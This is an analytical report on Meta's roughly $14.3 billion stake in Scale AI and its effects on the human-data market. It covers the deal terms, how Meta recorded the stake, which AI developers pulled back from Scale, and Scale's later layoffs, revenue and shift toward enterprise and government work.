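# Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI and its effect on the human-data market

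## The deal and what the documents say about it

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a San Francisco company that sells human-made training data to AI developers. As part of the deal, Meta hired Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. It was Meta's largest investment in an outside AI company, and several of Meta's competitors also relied on Scale as a supplier.

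### Human data and Scale's business before the deal

Human data is training or test data that people make or judge for AI models. A large language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. After this, it can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers teach it to do so in a second stage called post-training, which uses most human data.

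The data takes several forms. People may write example answers, which the AI then learns to imitate. They may also compare two answers and mark the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a scoring model, then adjusts the main model to favour answers that score well. A programmer or a chemist may also write a hard problem and a way to check the solution, so that the model can practise on it and have each attempt graded. This last kind of work requires professional or academic knowledge and is called expert annotation. In data labelling, which is older and simpler, people tag images, text or other records, for instance by drawing a box around every pedestrian in a street photograph.

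Developers buy much of their human data from data vendors, companies that find and manage the workers and sell the resulting data. A developer could recruit these people itself, but the skills it needs change from month to month, the work comes in bursts, and someone has to catch careless or dishonest answers.

Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016, and its early business was labelling data for self-driving cars. It later expanded into satellite imagery and e-commerce, according to Contrary Research. Guo left in 2018. By 2025 Scale was supplying OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Its revenue was $870 million in 2024, and it reportedly expected to more than double that in 2025, according to Stocktwits' *Meta Reportedly Finalizing $15B Stake in Scale AI* (2025).

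Some of Scale's customers were already shareholders before the deal. Fortune (2025) reported a few days beforehand that Meta and its competitor Microsoft had both joined a 2024 funding round that valued Scale at about $14 billion. Early in 2025, Scale was discussing a sale of existing shares at a valuation of $25 billion. In June, Meta increased its holding, and Scale lost its founder to Meta, one of its customers. A developer's orders to a data vendor can reveal what its models do badly and what it plans to fix, and within days the press was reporting that some of Meta's rivals were pulling back from Scale.

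### The announced terms

Scale announced the investment on 12 June 2025. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, gives the fullest short summary of the terms. It put the investment at $14.35 billion and Scale's value at more than $29 billion. Meta would hold a minority of the shares, and the two companies would "substantially expand" their commercial relationship, meaning Meta would buy more data from Scale. Wang would move to Meta but keep a seat on Scale's board. Fortune (2025) reported the day after the announcement that Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer and a former Uber Eats executive, had become interim chief executive.

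Scale would distribute proceeds from the investment to its shareholders and to "vested equity holders", mainly staff whose stock awards had become theirs to keep. In an ordinary funding round, a company issues new shares, keeps the cash and spends it on growth. This deal made Scale's owners much richer, but the company could not spend the distributed money on its operations, so its own funds grew by far less than $14 billion.

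It is unclear how much of the money stayed at Scale. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* (2025), a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Scale as paying out only "some of the funds" and using the investment to "accelerate innovation". Wilson Sonsini referred only to "proceeds". Neither account gives a breakdown.

The valuation follows from the price and the size of the stake:

$14.3 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $29.2 billion

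Using the law firm's more exact figure of $14.35 billion gives $29.3 billion. Either result fits Scale's "over $29 billion" and is about double the 2024 valuation. This is an implied valuation of the whole company, based on the price of a part, and it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the payment bought the entire 49%. Meta already held some shares, and if those count towards the 49%, the new money bought less and the implied valuation is higher. The second is that the payment was for shares alone, although Wang and a larger supply agreement came with them.

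Press figures for the deal run from $14.3 billion to about $15 billion. The lowest is the law firm's $14.35 billion with the last digit dropped. The highest comes from reports based on leaks in the days before the announcement. Those reports were sometimes inconsistent. Stocktwits relayed a $15 billion investment at a valuation near $25 billion, but $15 billion for 49% would imply a valuation of more than $30 billion. *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) uses a figure in between. The differences are small relative to the price, and $14.3 billion is the usual figure.

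### How Meta recorded the stake

Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2025), its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission for the three months to June, is the best evidence of what it bought, because a company's accounts carry legal penalties if they mislead. In the fifth note to the accounts, Meta described the purchase, completed in June 2025, as "a non-voting minority" of Scale's equity. It recorded $13.79 billion of the total consideration as an equity investment and stated that it does not have significant influence over Scale's operations.

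The $13.79 billion is about $510 million to $560 million less than the announced price, depending on which announced figure is used. Meta did not disclose in the note what the remainder paid for or where it appears in the accounts. If Meta paid only the equity entry for the 49%, the implied valuation drops to about $28.1 billion.

Under US accounting rules, an investor that holds 20% or more of a company's voting shares is presumed to have "significant influence" over it. Such an investor normally uses the equity method, adding its share of the company's profit or loss to its own results each quarter. Meta would probably have done this if its 49% stake in Scale had carried votes. Because Meta reported no significant influence, it uses the measurement alternative, which means it records the stake at cost and changes the figure only in two cases. If somebody buys or sells the same or similar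 Scale shares in an ordinary transaction, Meta adjusts to that observable price. If Meta judges that the stake has lost value, it records an impairment, which lowers the figure.

In the first half of 2025, Meta spent $15.2 billion in cash on stakes in private companies, mostly on Scale, up from $7 million in the same period of 2024. At the end of June it still owed another $651 million for such stakes. Scale then made up more than two thirds of the value of the investments Meta carried under the measurement alternative, so a large write-down would be hard to hide.

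Meta's accounts show no write-down of its Scale stake up to the spring of 2026. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), for the quarter to March, does not mention Scale in its note on private investments, but it gives the running total of impairments and other downward adjustments. That total was $624 million at the end of 2024, before the deal, and was still $624 million in June 2025, December 2025 and March 2026. Upward adjustments across all such holdings came to only $199 million between June 2025 and March 2026, and the holdings' total original cost barely changed. So unless Meta had sold part of the stake or changed its accounting method, it must still have been carrying Scale at within about $0.2 billion of the original $13.79 billion.

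The evidence for later quarters is thinner. Meta's profit for July to September 2026 was almost 50% below investors' expectations, and The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) attributes the shortfall to legal penalties, chiefly an $18 billion settlement with nearly all US states. A news story about earnings could omit a smaller charge elsewhere. There was also no newer price to which Meta would have to adjust. On 1 December 2026, Scale's latest confirmed valuation was still the $29 billion from Meta's own purchase, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026).

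An unchanged figure is only weak evidence that the stake has kept its value. Under the measurement alternative, the figure stays the same if nobody trades the shares and the owner has not concluded that they are impaired. Meta itself decides whether they are impaired, subject to its auditors and using better information about Scale than outsiders have.

### Terms without documents behind them

The supply agreement matters a good deal to Scale because a guaranteed order from Meta could make up for lost customers. Neither Wilson Sonsini nor Meta, in its note on the investment, stated the agreement's value. Any minimum that Meta must spend with Scale each year is undocumented, as are any conditions, such as years of service, on Wang's share of the payout.

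Accounts of the voting rights differ too. While the deal was still pending, Newcomer's *Wang Sells But Keeps Control of Scale AI* (2025), citing one unnamed person, reported that Meta would transfer the votes attached to its 49% to Wang. A Scale spokesperson later said the stake had no voting power, according to OODAloop's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang confirms departure for Meta* (2025), and Meta's filing describes it the same way. Meta has no vote under either account, but if it transferred its votes to Wang, a senior Meta executive would control almost half the votes in a company that sells to Meta's rivals. If the shares never had votes, the existing shareholders kept their relative power. The filing supports the nonvoting account, though it does not rule out a side agreement that gives Wang control by other means. Wang has kept a formal role at Scale in any case, as Sina Finance described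 him in December 2026 as its chairman as well as Meta's chief AI officer.

### Wang and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Wang told Scale's staff in a memo that "opportunities of this magnitude often come at a cost", and that this one meant his departure. A small group of Scale employees went with him. At Meta he became chief AI officer and took charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence loosely means AI that exceeds human intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was reportedly assembling a team of about 50 people for the new organisation while Meta was still negotiating the Scale deal.

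Meta set up the lab to revive an AI effort that had fallen behind those of Google and OpenAI. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts a podcast on which Zuckerberg and Wang said that the lab grew out of a single phone call and that Meta's chief financial officer warned failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". This is their own account, given more than a year later, but it suggests that Meta's leadership saw the lab as the larger bet and the Scale purchase as one part of it.

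Wang was an unusual choice to run a research laboratory. In another podcast interview, he said that he was neither an AI researcher nor a product designer and could not do the lab's key work himself, so he concentrated on recruiting people who could, according to IT之家's *Scale AI创始人汪滔谈创业管理* (2026). If his main job was to attract talent, Meta was buying his contacts, judgement of people and knowledge of the industry, and the deal had little to do with data production. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* also credits him with expertise in training and evaluating models, which is closer to Scale's business. The lab had released its first model by April, when Meta reported its first-quarter results (Meta, 2026).

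### Why a minority stake

Buying Scale outright in June 2025 would have invited a second antitrust challenge to Meta, because Scale supplied OpenAI and Google. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already suing to undo Meta's earlier purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The trial in that case had ended only weeks before, and the judge ruled for Meta that November.

The structure Meta chose avoids the usual trigger for an antitrust review. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before a large purchase of voting shares or assets, then wait, normally for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate. The requirement does not cover non-voting shares, and hiring an executive is not ordinarily a purchase of assets. Before the announcement, the technology news site The Information suggested that the deal might be designed to avoid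 extra scrutiny, according to Stocktwits.

Scale announced the investment on 12 June and Meta had completed it by the end of the month, well inside a normal antitrust waiting period. This suggests, but does not establish, that the companies did not notify regulators, because they could have notified early or obtained a quick release. Wilson Sonsini had two antitrust lawyers on its team, but a deal of this size would have them whatever its structure.

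Large technology companies had made three similar deals in 2024. Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, Amazon did much the same with Adept AI, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI. Each also paid to license the smaller company's technology. Fortune (2025) called Meta's version "the world's most expensive acqui-hire", meaning a purchase made mainly to get a company's people. The label fits Wang's move better than the rest of the deal. Inflection's investors got their money back and the company lost most of its staff, whereas Scale kept nearly all of its employees at first, and Meta now owns 49% of Scale. Newcomer asked whether the deal was more like Microsoft's deal with Inflection or its long partnership with OpenAI, and one of Scale's investors told Newcomer that the company was pitching it to them as the second.

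The FTC and the Justice Department can sue over any share purchase that may substantially lessen competition, even if the shares carry no votes and the deal did not require notification. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that it could review Microsoft's hiring from Inflection as a merger, and then cleared it. No regulator appears to have challenged Meta's investment in Scale.

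## Which customers pulled back, and how well that is known

Within a week of the announcement of Meta's investment, reporters had named Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI as customers that were leaving Scale or cutting back. Only OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was pulling back, and it denied that Meta was the reason.

### What a data vendor learns about its customers

A developer that orders human data reveals some of what it is working on to the vendor. Suppose Google wants its Gemini models to get better at reading company accounts. It gives the vendor's workers prompts, which are the questions or tasks the model has to handle, and instructions that spell out what counts as a good answer. The workers may then judge answers from an unreleased model, so the vendor can see how good it is before the public does. If the answers keep failing in the same way, Google orders more examples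 of that kind, and the vendor learns about the weakness. The vendor can also roughly judge how much Google cares about the problem from the size of the order.

Citing five unnamed sources, Reuters reported that companies competing with Meta feared their work with Scale could expose their research priorities and plans, because they often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products (republished by Ada Derana as *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal*, 2025). A lab that learned of a competitor's plans could copy its instructions, work on the same skill or time a release to come out first. *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025) reports that Garrett Lord, who runs the rival data vendor Handshake, compared the situation to a carmaker letting competitors into its factory. Lord stood to gain from these fears, but his comparison is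 fair because a data vendor sees how a model is made as well as how it turns out.

AI developers had lived for years with the risk that a shared data vendor would leak their plans to a rival. Such a vendor has a strong reason to keep its customers' secrets, because a leak would ruin its business. Google kept buying from Scale even though Meta had been a customer since 2019 and a shareholder since at least 2024. The 2025 deal raised Meta's stake to almost half and moved the person who had run Scale into Meta's AI leadership. It also weakened the incentive to protect customers' secrets. If a leak damaged Scale, Meta would bear only about half of the loss in Scale's value but keep the whole benefit of knowing a rival's plans. Part of any profit Scale made on Google's orders would also belong indirectly to Meta.

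### Meta's access and Wang's board seat

Owning nonvoting shares does not give Meta a right to read a customer's files. American company law generally lets shareholders request some corporate records, such as board minutes and financial statements, but these would not normally include the instructions and model outputs in a customer's project. Large investors often negotiate for regular financial reports as well, but Meta has not disclosed whether it did. If such reports broke down revenue by customer, Meta could use them to track a competitor's spending on human data.

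Wang's seat on Scale's board is a more direct problem. Directors supervise the business, so they normally see much more than shareholders do, and they might well discuss Scale's largest customers and their contracts. Wang owes Scale a legal duty as a director while working full-time for Meta, one of the main competitors of Scale's customers.

Scale responded on 18 June 2025 in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025). It promised not to give Meta access to its internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. Meta would have the same protections and restrictions as any other customer. Wang would take no part in daily management or in work for customers. He would have to keep Scale's information confidential and stay out of matters where his two roles conflicted. Scale also kept each customer's data separate and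 had outside firms test its security.

Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, repeated the message in interviews. He told Bloomberg that Meta had no "preferential access" (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). According to CryptoRank, he also said that the board could not see client-specific data and that Meta would get no additional board seat, which went further than the published promises.

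These measures mostly protect information that reaches Scale after the deal. Separate storage can stop a Meta employee from opening Google's files, but Wang already knew a lot about Scale's customers. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that roughly ten employees went with him, and some of them presumably knew a lot too. Wang and these employees may still owe Scale a duty of confidentiality, but a breach would be very hard to detect because nobody outside can tell whether an executive's idea about what to train next came from remembering a competitor's order.

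A former employee told Forbes that some Scale staff worried about Meta's access to past projects, although most contracts required Scale to delete the data when a project ended. Staff could still remember details after the files were deleted. Scale also did not name anyone outside the company to check that Wang, now reportedly its chairman, recused himself when he should. None of these accounts alleges that Meta obtained a competitor's data, but the possibility could be reason enough to leave for a customer that could use other vendors.

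### Google

Google was Scale's largest customer, and its planned exit is the best-sourced of the exits that no company has confirmed. Five people told Reuters that Google planned to cut ties with Scale after the news of Meta's stake, and that it had talked to several of Scale's competitors that week about taking over much of the work. Two of the five said the structure of data-labelling contracts would let Google leave quickly. Google declined to comment, and Scale would not discuss Google specifically.

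The Reuters sources put Google's spending with Scale at about $150 million in 2024, when Scale's revenue was $870 million:

$150 million ÷ $870 million ≈ 17%

Scale could survive losing a sixth of its revenue. One source said that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025. If Google bought at an even pace, roughly $110 million of that was still unspent when Meta's deal came in mid-June, so Google's exit could have reduced Scale's revenue that year by about that much at most. The effect on profit would have been smaller, since Scale would also have had fewer workers to pay. The larger danger was that several customers would leave at once, because a handful of AI developers provided most of Scale's revenue.

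Reuters reported only a plan, but there is some evidence that Google acted on it. Contractors, the freelance workers who make much of Scale's data, told Business Insider that projects for Meta's competitors had been paused and that they had little or nothing left to do. Nguyen quotes one who had worked on Google-related tasks as saying that work had been "extremely scarce" and might now have "dried up almost completely". This person was well placed to notice a sudden stop and had no obvious reason to invent one. But the remark suggests that Google's orders, or at least this contractor's share of them, had been shrinking before the deal.

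By November, CNBC reported that Google had "paused" its work with Scale, in an article that Newsio reposted as *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025). A pause leaves room for Google to return, unlike the complete break that Reuters described.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the four to have spoken on the record, and it gave two different messages within about a week. Just after the announcement, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference in Paris that the company would keep working with Scale. She said that OpenAI used many data vendors, that acquisitions were bound to happen, and that AI companies would slow innovation if they "ice each other out" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*).

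On 18 June OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale. It told CNBC that it had been doing so over the previous six to 12 months and that Meta's investment had not influenced the decision, according to Newsio's *Scale AI not 'winding down' following Meta deal* (2025). A spokesperson said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, according to Metz's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). The spokesperson added that OpenAI was now building models that reason through problems and agents that carry out tasks with little help, and that it needed more specialised knowledge than Scale could provide.

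The two statements can both be true, since a company that is phasing out a vendor is still working with it. Friar may have been referring to the remaining contracts, or being polite. But Friar did not indicate in Paris that OpenAI had been pulling back since 2024.

OpenAI had a reason to play down Meta's part, since it would not want to look as if a competitor had forced it to change suppliers. But earlier reporting supports its account of the timing. Days before OpenAI's confirmation, Reuters reported that OpenAI had decided to pull back several months earlier, and Forbes had reported much the same. Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI spent far less with Scale than Google did.

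### Microsoft and xAI

The evidence that Microsoft and xAI pulled back is thin. Reuters reported that Microsoft was backing away from Scale, but gave no amount, date or reason specific to Microsoft. A single source told Reuters that xAI was looking to leave. Microsoft declined to comment and xAI did not reply.

Three contractors also told Business Insider that their xAI projects, known as Xylophone, had been on hold since the Meta announcement. Their accounts suggest that xAI paused some work, though a developer can pause a project for many reasons and three people see only a small part of xAI's work. No similar contractor accounts support the report about Microsoft.

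### How much of this the deal caused

Google is the strongest evidence that the deal drove customers away from Scale. Three of Reuters' sources said that Google had been trying to spread its work across more vendors for over a year, but that Meta's move led it to seek to leave Scale on all its key contracts. Google had been planning to raise its spending with Scale by a third, from $150 million to $200 million, which suggests that it didn't already intend to leave, though the $200 million figure comes from one person. Before the deal, Google seems to have wanted to keep Scale as one of several vendors.

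By its own account, OpenAI began pulling back from Scale at least six months before the deal, so the deal cannot have started the withdrawal. It may have hastened the end, but OpenAI denies this and no public evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI said it was pulling back because it was moving towards expert annotation. Scale had built its business on large numbers of contractors doing simple labelling. Although it had since recruited people with doctorates and nursing qualifications, OpenAI was giving more of its work to newer vendors such as Mercor, which specialises in finding experts.

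Scale might eventually have lost some of Google's work to the same shift, so it is too simple to attribute every customer departure in 2025 to Meta's investment. Competing vendors encouraged that reading. Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, told Reuters that neutrality had become "essential", and Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, described a "huge influx" of customers phasing out Scale, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Begins 'Phasing Out' Scale AI, but It's Not Because of Meta*. Both could see new orders arriving, but they were selling alternatives to Scale and so were not neutral judges of why customers were switching.

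The timing suggests that the deal influenced Microsoft and xAI's decisions to pull back from Scale. There is too little information about either company's earlier dealings with Scale to say more.

### Which customers came back

Scale has maintained that it did not lose these customers. In November 2025 its chief financial officer, Dennis Cinelli, told CNBC that Scale worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies" and was "still in business with all our customers", but he would not name any. At the time, Scale's website listed Meta as a customer but not OpenAI, Google or xAI, and none of the three answered CNBC's questions.

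Cinelli's claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement five months earlier, unless OpenAI had changed its mind or was still finishing old contracts. The claim could also be technically true, since a developer that has cut its orders by 90% is still a customer. The missing names are not conclusive, because AI developers often prefer to keep their suppliers private. But Scale had a strong reason to display Google's name if Google had allowed it.

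A year later, at least two of them may have been buying from Scale again. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scale's frontier data team, which supplies the most advanced AI developers, as serving labs "including OpenAI and Google". The article covered job cuts in that team and drew on a Business Insider report from a few days earlier.

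This is weak evidence because it is a passing description in a second-hand article, and the writer may have taken it from an old list of clients. Scale's statement about the cuts refers only to "AI lab and enterprise customers". Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have confirmed publicly that it is buying from Scale again, and the article gives no amounts. Both plausibly buy something, since Google could have ended its pause and OpenAI, which uses many vendors, could have found a use for Scale on particular projects. But one phrase in a news story is not enough to show that either has gone back to its earlier level of spending. The evidence that Microsoft or xAI returned is weaker still, because it rests on Cinelli's general claim.

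### Meta as a customer

Meta, unlike its competitors, planned to "deepen" its data work with Scale, according to a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). If Google was Scale's largest customer in 2024, at about $150 million, then Meta spent less than that. The $14.3 billion would have covered more than 95 years of Meta's purchases at their 2024 rate, so securing a supply of data cannot have been its main reason for paying so much. To replace Google's orders, Meta would have had to at least double its spending with Scale.

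Meta also kept using other vendors. In August 2025 TechCrunch reported, citing unnamed people, that Meta's new AI lab was also working with Mercor and Surge AI, both competitors of Scale, and that some researchers there thought Scale's data was of low quality. Meta disputed the complaint. Using several vendors is normal, as Friar had said of OpenAI, and does not by itself mean that Meta was unhappy with Scale. The complaint about quality is more significant because it resembles OpenAI's reason for leaving, and Meta's own researchers had no reason to fear Meta.

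By 2026 Meta was also making human data with its own staff. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had drafted engineers to label data in a unit of 6,500 people, though not all of them necessarily labelled data. Many employees hated it, and some called the unit "the gulag". In June an employee interrupted a livestream open to thousands of colleagues to insult an executive, according to a recording heard by WIRED. Meta's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious".

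Programmers at a large technology company are an expensive source of labels. Scale and its competitors could already find skilled people, and Reuters put the price of a single expert annotation at up to $100. Meta may have wanted data that outsiders could not easily supply, such as examples drawn from its own code and internal tools. Secrecy is another possible motive. Foody had told Reuters in 2025 that many AI labs wanted to hire their own labellers to keep their data secure, and Meta had as much to hide from a shared vendor as Google did. Meta's researchers may also still have been dissatisfied with the data they could buy. Meta still needed to produce data itself, even though it owned 49% of a data vendor.

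Meta also tried to collect training data from employees as they worked. It paused that programme in June 2026 after staff objected to the loss of privacy, according to International Business Times UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026).

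## Layoffs, revenue and strategy at Scale after the deal

On 16 July 2025, less than five weeks after announcing Meta's investment, Scale laid off about 200 of its roughly 1,400 full-time employees, according to CRN's *Scale AI Layoffs Hit 14 Percent Of Staff After Meta's $14.8B Investment*. It also stopped working with 500 of its thousands of contractors. The cuts fell mainly on the generative AI division, which made human data for companies such as Google and OpenAI.

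### Two explanations for the July 2025 cuts

Droege, the interim chief executive, explained the cuts in a memo that several news outlets obtained. He wrote that Scale had expanded its GenAI capacity "too quickly over the past year", which had left the division with too many layers and too much bureaucracy, according to GovTech. Scale merged its 16 teams, which it called pods, into five: code, languages, experts, experimental and audio. Droege also cited "shifts in market demand". He hoped the changes would help Scale win back customers that had "slowed down" their work with it, according to The Verge Today.

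If overhiring alone caused the layoffs, the problem began about a year before them, and Scale would have needed to cut jobs even without Meta's investment. Weinberg and Huang reported in *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale* that Scale had already fallen short of its own goals while Wang was still in charge.

The remark about customers suggests the deal played a part, because Google was reportedly planning to leave over Meta's stake. But Droege did not blame Meta in the memo, and OpenAI had begun reducing its work with Scale months before the investment.

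The two explanations are compatible, since whether a company has too many staff depends on how much work it has. Scale had hired for a year in which it expected revenue to double. Google then pulled back, which removed some of the work those people would have done. The deal probably made the cuts larger or brought them forward, though a new chief executive might have reorganised a division of 16 teams anyway.

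Scale was not short of cash. Droege called it "well-funded" in the memo, and that November its chief financial officer, Cinelli, told CNBC (2025) that it had $1 billion on its balance sheet, which implies that most of Meta's $14.3 billion had gone to shareholders. While it cut the data business, Scale planned to hire hundreds of people to build and sell AI systems for companies and governments.

### Growth after the deal

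In September 2025, in his first public interview since taking over, Droege said, "We've grown every single month since the deal happened" (Axios, *Scale AI's Jason Droege*). He put revenue from the applications business, which builds AI systems for companies and governments, at $200 million to $300 million and called the data business "very, very large". Axios first applied that range to each business, then corrected the article. It is unclear whether Droege meant revenue for 2025 or recent sales scaled up to a full year.

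Monthly growth since June is compatible with a large loss of customers. Suppose Scale's revenue fell from $70 million a month to $50 million when customers paused their projects in June, then grew by 3% a month. By September it would have grown every month since the deal but still be only about $55 million a month.

In its review of 2025, Scale AI (2026) described that year's revenue as its highest ever. It said the data business had performed best in the second half and was "now profitable", which suggests that the business had previously lost money. If "best" refers to revenue, data sales were higher after the deal than before it, despite the lost orders.

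Meta may have supplied much of that growth. PulseAugur's *Scale AI pivots to AI reliability post-Meta deal*, a machine-written summary of a Forbes article, attributes part of Scale's 2025 revenue to a multi-year service agreement with Meta. The job board Simplify cites a Forbes estimate that Meta has pledged to make purchases equal to nearly half of Scale's sales every year through 2030. On sales of about $1 billion, that would be just under $500 million a year, more than three times what Google reportedly spent with Scale in 2024.

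Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit the companies' announced plan to expand their commercial relationship. If the estimate is right, Meta alone could more than replace Google's orders, so growth in Scale's total revenue is weak evidence of whether other AI developers still trusted it. Meta spent less than $150 million with Scale in 2024, and other customers spent at least $720 million. If Scale's revenue in 2026 is about $1 billion and Meta provides almost half, the other customers will spend a little over $500 million, a drop of more than a quarter. Total revenue of about $1.2 billion would make up most of that drop.

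### Revenue and headcount

Scale is a private company and does not publish accounts. The best available figure for its 2025 revenue is the one it gave Forbes in May 2026: just under $1 billion, up from $870 million in 2024. That is growth of less than 15%:

$1,000 million ÷ $870 million ≈ 1.15

Scale may have rounded up its 2025 revenue figure of "just under $1 billion". In August 2025 a spokesperson told CNBC that revenue in 2024 had been "close to $1 billion", when it was $870 million. If the 2025 figure is equally loose, Scale barely grew that year.

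Two other figures of about $1 billion measure different things. Scale attributed its record year to over $1 billion in "new business", probably the value of contracts signed, which customers may pay for over several years. Heath reports that Scale reached a billion-dollar annual run rate, meaning recent sales extrapolated to a full year. He adds that Scale signed more than half of the year's contracts in one quarter, so a few large deals, perhaps including Meta's, may have provided much of the new business.

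Fortune reported that, before the deal, Scale had forecast revenue of about $2 billion for 2025. It missed by about $1 billion, and the known customer losses explain only a small part of that. Google had perhaps $110 million left to spend with Scale in 2025 at the time of the deal, and OpenAI spent far less than Google. Microsoft and xAI would have had to cancel several hundred million dollars of orders to explain the rest, although Google was Scale's largest customer. The forecast was probably already far too high before Meta invested.

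A year earlier, Wang had told Fortune (2024) that annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of continuing business, would reach $1.4 billion by the end of 2024, and that Scale expected to be profitable by then. Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million is consistent with that forecast. If recurring revenue had tripled during the year to reach $1.4 billion, total revenue would have been roughly $850 million to $930 million, because sales would have been much lower in the early months. But Scale could not have entered 2025 at a rate of $1.4 billion and finished the year below $1 billion without losing a lot of business. Since Weinberg and Huang reported missed targets, Scale probably never reached that rate.

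The July layoffs reduced Scale's headcount from 1,400 to about 1,200 full-time employees. By May 2026 it had risen to more than 1,300, according to Axios (2026). Faisal describes headcount as having fallen to roughly 1,300 by the middle of that year, which is correct relative to the level before the layoffs but omits the hiring in between.

| Date or period | Measure | Figure | Status | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
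| 2024 | Revenue | $870 million | Actual | Forbes |
| 2025, before the deal | Revenue for 2025 | About $2 billion | Forecast | Fortune |
| 2025 | Revenue | Just under $1 billion | Company claim | Forbes |
| 2026 | Revenue | More than $1 billion | Forecast (reported aim) | Faisal |
| July 2025, before cuts | Full-time staff | About 1,400 | Actual, as reported | CRN |
| Mid-2026 | Full-time staff | About 1,300 | Actual, as reported | Faisal |

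### Enterprise and government work

Scale's applications business sells to organisations that want to use AI but do not develop large models. Its engineers adapt a system to a customer's own tasks and try to make it dependable. Droege told Axios that customers had seen AI products work beautifully most of the time and then make huge mistakes, which put them off using the technology. In "The Reliability Race", a memo to staff, he presented fixing this unreliability as Scale's main purpose.

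Scale had been in the business since at least 2020, when it began working for the Pentagon. Forbes reports that Droege's first priority as chief executive was to shift investment from data labelling to this business. Meta's stake gave Scale another reason to do this, because hospitals and armies do not compete with Meta to build AI models and so have less to fear from a supplier that Meta partly owns. Scale's newer customers include the Mayo Clinic, the oil company BP and the insurer Allianz.

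The two defence contracts that Droege promoted in September 2025 should not be added to Scale's revenue for that year. One was a $99 million deal with the US Army. The other was a Pentagon agreement with a ceiling of $100 million, which is the most the government can spend under it, and it may spend much less. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) explains that individual defence units start their own projects under the Pentagon agreement at prices negotiated in advance, and the Pentagon's AI office pays part of the cost. Scale earns money only when units place orders and it delivers the work.

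In May 2026, after only eight months, the Pentagon raised the $100 million ceiling to $500 million. Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, wrote on Scale's behalf that demand had exceeded the original limit. Dan Tadross, who leads Scale's public sector business, said that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Both speak for Scale, but the increase supports their account, because the Pentagon had little reason to raise a limit that its units were not close to reaching. The original $100 million now looks like a fair guide to demand, though the orders could take years to become revenue. There is no similar evidence yet for the new $500 million ceiling.

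Scale has also lost government work. Simplify reports that Enabled Intelligence, a startup, won a $708 million contract to take over Scale's work for a US intelligence agency, and that a court upheld the award. But Scale was recruiting heavily for government work in October 2026, when 57 of its 183 open jobs were in its public sector teams.

Scale described the Middle East as its fastest-growing region and expected its international business to double in 2026. In Qatar it built AI applications for government bodies and the national museums.

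### A new chief executive and the December 2026 cuts

On 30 July 2026 Scale AI (2026) named Francis deSouza as its permanent chief executive, starting on 10 August. He had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and had earlier run the genomics company Illumina. The choice surprised at least some people. Forbes had reported in May that employees saw Droege as the long-term leader despite his interim title.

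Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interpreted the appointment as a move away from data labelling because deSouza's background was in selling to businesses. Scale expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, or by about January 2028, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). But deSouza told Axios that demand for data labelling would also keep growing.

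Applications could overtake data because applications revenue grows quickly, because data sales shrink, or both. Scale expected applications revenue to roughly double in 2026. If Droege's figure of $200 million to $300 million was the total for 2025, applications would bring in $400 million to $600 million in 2026. With total revenue only a little above $1 billion, the data business would also bring in perhaps $400 million to $600 million. Meta's reported pledge of nearly $500 million could cover most of that, so little would come from OpenAI, Google and all other data customers. These figures are rough, and if total revenue were well above $1 billion, those customers could account for more.

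In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the frontier data team that serves leading AI developers. Business Insider broke the story on 3 December and Scale confirmed the restructuring, according to Faisal. Scale spokesperson Joe Osborne said the company was "continuing to invest in our frontier data business" and was reorganising the team to suit customers' changing needs. DeSouza said he remained committed to the frontier data business.

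Scale had now made two rounds of cuts in its data business in 17 months while expanding its work for companies and governments, and it gave no spending figure to support Osborne's statement. A company can still invest in a business while cutting a team there, for instance by replacing generalists with specialists or people with software. Faisal calls the December cuts an aftershock of Meta's investment. Another possible cause given in the article is that large AI developers are doing more of their data work themselves and want more specialised help with the rest.

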